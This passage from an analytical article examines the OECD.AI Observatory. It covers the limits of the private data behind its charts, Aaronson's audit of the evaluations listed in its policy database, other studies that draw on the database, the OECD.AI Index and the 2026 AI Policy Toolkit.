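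Software contributions are even harder to assign to a country. The OECD's *GitHub data* reports that it could link 55% of contributions to public AI projects to a country in 2018, 42% in 2023 and 33.1% in 2025. The OECD divides the rest among countries in the same proportions, which is accurate only if programmers who hide their location are distributed across countries in the same way as those who reveal it. For Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the OECD's *Stack Overflow* reports that the share it could link to a country was about 25% in June 2022.

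LinkedIn's coverage varies by country. The OECD normally includes a country only if LinkedIn covers at least 40% of its labour force. It makes an exception for India because of the country's economic importance, and warns that the Indian figures may be incomplete. In the second note, China and Germany were exceptions too.

Changes in how the source data are collected can also affect a chart. OpenAlex's data dropped in 2024, mainly because it changed how it collected and processed records, so a fall in a country's AI papers that year may not mean that the country did less research.

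Some of the live data are out of date. A notice on the OECD's *Live data* page says that the section is being updated and may not show the most recent figures. The LinkedIn skills data described in the current method end in 2023, and the method's examples of AI literacy include GPT-3 and Google Bard.

### What private data gain and cost

The main advantage of private data is that they are available quickly. In February 2026, the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) reported that AI firms had received USD 258.7 billion of the USD 427.1 billion in venture capital invested worldwide in the year that had just ended. Private data also cover activities that few governments record, such as dataset downloads or model prices.

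The drawback is that companies decide much of what the OECD can measure. When the OECD moved from Microsoft's graph to OpenAlex, it also changed its measure of quality. Microsoft also owns LinkedIn and GitHub, so its decisions can affect the charts on both skills and software. The OECD warns users that the results may differ from its own research, but argues that timely figures with a published method are useful while better definitions are being developed.

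How companies are described also affects the results. According to the OECD's *Preqin data*, the OECD identifies AI start-ups partly by searching their descriptions for terms such as "machine learning". AI's share of venture capital rose from 30% in 2022 to 61% in 2025, and some of that rise may come from start-ups that began to describe themselves as AI companies.

For the 2026 OECD article *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the Observatory's team used estimates from the web traffic company SimilarWeb to count visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Average use in the GPAI countries covered rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% a year later. Private data like these can be tested against a survey. The estimates had a correlation of 0.63 with a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and 0.78 with figures from Microsoft.

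The team called this strong agreement, but a correlation of 0.63 means that the SimilarWeb figures account for only about 40% of the differences between countries in the official survey. They matched another company's estimates more closely. The survey and the web data also measure different things, since Eurostat asks about any use of generative AI in the past three months, while the OECD's figures leave out people who use only the apps. The web data are good enough to show that use is growing quickly, but a country's exact rank is less reliable.

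They also lacked usable figures for nine of GPAI's 46 members, including Estonia, Iceland, Malta and Senegal. Most of the nine are small countries, the kind of user Plonk had in mind.

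## How governments and researchers have used it

The best-documented user of the policy database is the OECD itself, whose analysts have written several reviews of national AI policy from its entries.

### The OECD's own reviews

Galindo and colleagues used the database in their April 2021 overview to tabulate the sectors that 21 countries had singled out in their AI plans. All 21 had picked health care and nearly all had picked transport, but only three had picked finance. The overview also compares how governments consulted people about their plans. Expert groups, workshops and seminars were the most common methods, though Canada and Chile had also asked ordinary citizens. Spending was harder to compare because governments often do not state how much of a research budget goes to AI, and the OECD had no method for tracking it across countries.

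The OECD's next review, the working paper *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on*, gave more space to regulation. It covers initiatives that governments had reported by May 2023, including ethics frameworks, AI laws and regulatory sandboxes, with examples for each of the ten Principles. Lucia Russo and Noah Oder wrote an article on the same subject for the OECD's website in October 2023.

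In 2024 the OECD used the database to report to its Council on whether governments were following the Principles. The OECD found that 41 of the 46 countries that had signed up to them had a national AI strategy, and three more were writing one. It also counted 850 initiatives from these countries and the EU, which it took as a sign of commitment to the Principles.

The database is weak evidence that the Principles led governments to adopt AI policies. Contact points fill in a form saying which Principles each policy addresses, so almost any AI policy can count as implementing one of them. Many governments would have paid for AI research and training without a recommendation from the OECD, and Canada's strategy is two years older than the Principles.

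In their 2021 review, Galindo and colleagues expected governments to monitor and evaluate their AI strategies more often as the strategies matured. Three years later, the OECD described such monitoring as "still rare" and made the same forecast again. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly reports that Finland, France and Hungary were the only EU countries that had set indicators for judging the results of their AI policies.

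### Aaronson's audit

Susan Aaronson of George Washington University examined the database between April and August 2022 and published a draft paper that September. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the final version, *Building Trust in AI*, in 2023, after the OECD had commented on the draft. Aaronson considers the site the world's best source on public AI policy, but in the draft she also called it a missed opportunity to find out which policies work best.

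She and her research assistant, Emily Tyler, compared the 814 entries with what governments had published at home. Without the 30 blanks and four duplicates, 780 entries remained, and governments had marked 48 of these as evaluated. For Aaronson, an evaluation has to examine whether a programme met its objectives, and it has to explain its method. Few of the 48 passed:

| What Aaronson found | Entries |
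|---|---|
| A completed evaluation | 4 |
| An evaluation in progress | 3 |
| No link to an evaluation | 27 |
| A report instead of an evaluation | 8 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government website without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document she could not translate | 1 |

Only one of the four completed evaluations that Aaronson found through the database assesses an AI strategy. CIFAR, the institute that led Canada's AI strategy, produced that 2020 evaluation with the consultancy Accenture, and they concluded that the country's AI centres had become a "coordinated and flourishing ecosystem". The other Canadian evaluation is about genetics research. Denmark's assesses a general innovation fund, and Norway's, from 2011, examines its data protection authority.

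More evaluations may exist, since Aaronson counted only those a persistent visitor could find through the site, and contact points may have left out others. She did not find the Norwegian evaluation at the link in its entry and had to ask for it by e-mail.

The OECD replied that most of the initiatives had started in 2019 or 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. Its staff said they encouraged governments to evaluate their own programmes and consider what data they would need. Aaronson answered that some programmes, such as the Italian and Belgian research centres, were decades old, and asked why governments had not made evaluation a priority.

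Her examples do not fully answer the OECD's point, because those centres did not begin as AI policies. Canada's strategy, which started in 2017 and had an evaluation by October 2020, is a better example. At that pace, governments that started in 2019 should have had some evaluation to show by late 2022, though those that started in 2020 could fairly ask for more time. In 2024 the OECD found that monitoring was still rare, which suggests that lack of time was not the main problem.

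The OECD could have prevented many of the faults in the database. A form that required a link for every policy marked as evaluated would have stopped 27 of the 41 failed claims, and software that tests links would have found the three error pages. Blank and duplicate entries are also easy to catch. Someone would have had to open the remaining links to notice that eight led to reports and two to websites with no evaluation. The untranslated Japanese document may be a good evaluation.

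However, better forms would not have produced evaluations that governments never carried out. Governments also called other documents evaluations. Poland linked to its AI strategy, and Germany linked to an update of its strategy with two pages on progress.

It is harder to say who is responsible for missing and outdated information. OECD staff told Aaronson that contact points, who choose what to list, may not hear from every agency that works on AI. For example, only Argentina and Egypt listed their part in UNESCO's work on AI ethics, although many other countries were involved.

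Aaronson also searched the titles of entries for words such as "trustworthy" and "ethical". She found them in 41, or 5%, and suggested that few initiatives were directly about trust in AI. This test is too strict, since the OECD listed 170 initiatives under its values-based principles, and Aaronson acknowledges that her search missed relevant policies such as Canada's directive on automated decisions.

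She proposed that governments review each other's main AI programmes, as they already do at the OECD for development aid. OECD staff would then not have to judge the organisation's own members. Her other model was a 2018 American law that requires federal agencies to appoint evaluation officers and publish an annual evaluation plan.

### Outside studies

Aaronson's research group also studied whether governments involve the public. According to the CIGI paper, which covered 68 countries and the EU, most governments invited comments on proposed data laws, but mainly experts, companies, officials and organised groups took part. Zable and Aaronson (2022) found very little public participation in AI strategies. Self-reported entries don't reliably show how much the public participated, because a contact point can truthfully report a consultation that hardly anyone answered. In the audit, Aaronson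 found no evidence for some of the consultations that governments had listed.

Other researchers have used the site mainly to find documents. In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) examined whether governments back their aims with suitable measures. They took strategies from OECD.AI in January 2025, choosing countries from different regions and with different styles of government. They describe the sample as "15-20" strategies, but their table lists 20 countries.

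Two coders searched each strategy for 12 aims, such as economic competitiveness and ethical AI, and 10 types of measure, such as research funding and regulation. They scored each pairing of an aim with a measure from 0 to 3, giving 0 if either was missing, 1 if both were present but unconnected, and 3 if the strategy explained how the measure would serve the aim. Economic competitiveness had the strongest links, especially to funding and new institutions. Ethical aims often lacked matching regulation.

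Azin and Zandhessami read the strategies themselves, so flattering summaries by contact points should not have affected the scores much. The age of the documents is a bigger problem. They report using the latest version of each strategy on the site, but the newest document in their table is the British strategy from September 2021. They used Canada's 2017 strategy, although Canada had published an update in 2022, and Spain's 2020 strategy, although Spain had published a new one in 2024. Either the database lacked the newer versions or the researchers missed them. Their results describe strategies from before ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act, when few governments had specific AI rules to write about.

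Faveri and Bhasin (2026) included the newer strategies in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. They searched OECD.AI too, but considered existing lists outdated or based on different definitions of a strategy. They therefore checked 205 countries one by one, accepting only documents that were entirely about AI and covered the whole country. They found national strategies in 95 countries and analysed 74 documents that were publicly available in English.

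Of these 74 strategies, 71 support AI research and 68 call for ethical use of AI. Only 23 have human rights among their goals, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin warn that governments risk losing public trust if they use the language of ethics without policies to support it.

Such counts depend heavily on how a strategy is defined. Aaronson classed 174 of the database's entries in August 2022 as strategies, because she included any government planning document. Under Faveri and Bhasin's narrower definition, only 68 countries worldwide had a national AI strategy at the end of that year.

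### The OECD.AI Index

In February 2026 the OECD published the OECD.AI Index, which combines 28 indicators. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, used its scores to compare France and the United States as part of a study of how well countries can correct bad decisions about AI. The scores cover 38 countries, without China, and refer to 2024:

| Component | France | United States | Median of 38 countries |
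|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.345 |
| Infrastructure | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Jobs and skills | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Policy environment | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| International co-operation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The United States is far ahead in research but only average in jobs and skills, which is surprising for a country with so many leading AI companies. Tran warns against comparing gaps across components, because each measures something different. France's lead over the median in policy, for example, cannot be meaningfully compared with its lead in infrastructure.

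Tran mainly objects that the scores measure what a country has rather than whether its institutions work. A high policy score does not show that a citizen can challenge a harmful AI system or that anyone has the power to switch it off. France scores a hundredth of a point higher than the United States for co-operation, but that does not show that it shares more knowledge.

Self-reporting may affect the Index as well. In 2024 the OECD planned to build it partly from the database of national policies. If the policy score depends on those entries, a government could improve its score by reporting more without changing any policy.

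### The AI Policy Toolkit

The OECD released the AI Policy Toolkit in June 2026 to help governments find gaps in their policies and see how other countries have filled them. *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes how the toolkit works.

An official first selects a country and one or more of six subjects:

- governance and institutions
- research, investment and commercialisation
- energy, connectivity and computing power
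- data governance
- adoption and use
- skills and education

The questionnaire then lists specific measures, starting with basic ones such as a national strategy and moving to more advanced ones such as enforcement. For each measure, the official chooses "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". Ministries can share the work and save their progress. At the end, they get an editable list of gaps.

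An early draft followed the AI Principles, but officials were unsure where some questions belonged. Regulatory sandboxes, for example, could go under governance or the policy environment. The six subjects are closer to how ministries divide their work. The OECD also left out scores, because governments wanted guidance and did not want to be ranked.

Two choices make the list of gaps less reliable. An official who does not know whether another ministry trains its staff in AI has to give the same answer as one who knows that it does not. The first version also leaves out any measure for which the OECD has no relevant example, so a problem that no government has tackled will not appear. The OECD does publish a list of the missing measures.

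The second part of the Toolkit finds examples, and officials can go straight to it if they already know what they need. The OECD's software has already divided policy documents and OECD publications into short passages and searched for those closest in meaning to each topic, such as training civil servants in AI. It considers up to 50 documents for each topic and region. Three language models then assess whether each document deals with the topic in substance.

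A document is included in the results if at least two of the three models accept it with enough confidence, and excluded if all three reject it. OECD analysts decide the doubtful cases. The ministry sees up to three examples from its own region, or up to ten from around the world. It can open an example and ask questions about it, and the answers appear next to the pages they come from.

People review a document only when the models give uncertain or conflicting answers. This is the weak point, because all three are OpenAI models and may well make the same mistakes. The OECD has not yet tested their answers against a fixed set of human judgements. Showing the original page beside each answer is a good safeguard against invented details, but it cannot help an official find a document that the models wrongly rejected.

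The OECD held four regional workshops and 14 user interviews while designing the Toolkit. Some interviewees replied in writing. Six interviewees were from Asia-Pacific, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, two from Europe and one from the Middle East. None was from Africa, although African officials took part in a workshop in March 2026. The OECD did not formally test the whole system before releasing it.

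Officials told the OECD that writing a strategy was easier than turning it into specific measures when they had little money or expertise. Factsheets with practical guidance on this are due to form the third part of the Toolkit, but they were not ready for the first release.

### Looking for a policy that changed

To illustrate how the tool could help, the Toolkit's documentation describes a digital ministry in an emerging economy that discovers it has an AI strategy but no oversight mechanism, and looks up how countries in its region created one. The documentation doesn't name the country or give a date or resulting policy.

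Praise for the site is easier to find than evidence of its effects. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) calls it "a must read for policymakers" and recommends its collection of nearly 700 initiatives, but this does not show that policymakers have used it.

The OECD's report to its Council gives more substantial examples. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the AI Principles for their national strategies, and Denmark and Ireland included them in guidelines for the public sector. The EU adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system in its AI Act. These effects on policy come from the Principles and the definition, which governments could have used without the website.

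The EU and the United States cited the OECD.AI website's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI in a joint plan for measuring AI risks. The catalogue is separate from the policy database, and the citation alone does not show that the catalogue changed the plan.

In a December 2023 OECD survey, governments described the Observatory as important for sharing information and asked for more case studies, benchmarks and examples of success. The survey may not represent all 46 countries, since only 17 governments answered one question and seven answered another. The site had more than 50,000 users a month in mid-2023, but the OECD did not report how many worked for governments.

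Neither the Council report nor the Toolkit's documentation identifies a government that changed a policy after using the database. Such cases may exist but go unrecorded, because an official who borrows an idea from another country has little reason to record where they found it. The OECD could look for them with little effort by asking contact points, in its regular requests for updates, whether an entry from another country had influenced a new policy.

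The Toolkit's supporters expect this kind of evidence. *The OECD AI Policy Toolkit*, the OECD's launch article, is written from the perspective of Costa Rica, which hosted one of the workshops. It predicts that there will be concrete cases to point to within a year, or by about June 2027.
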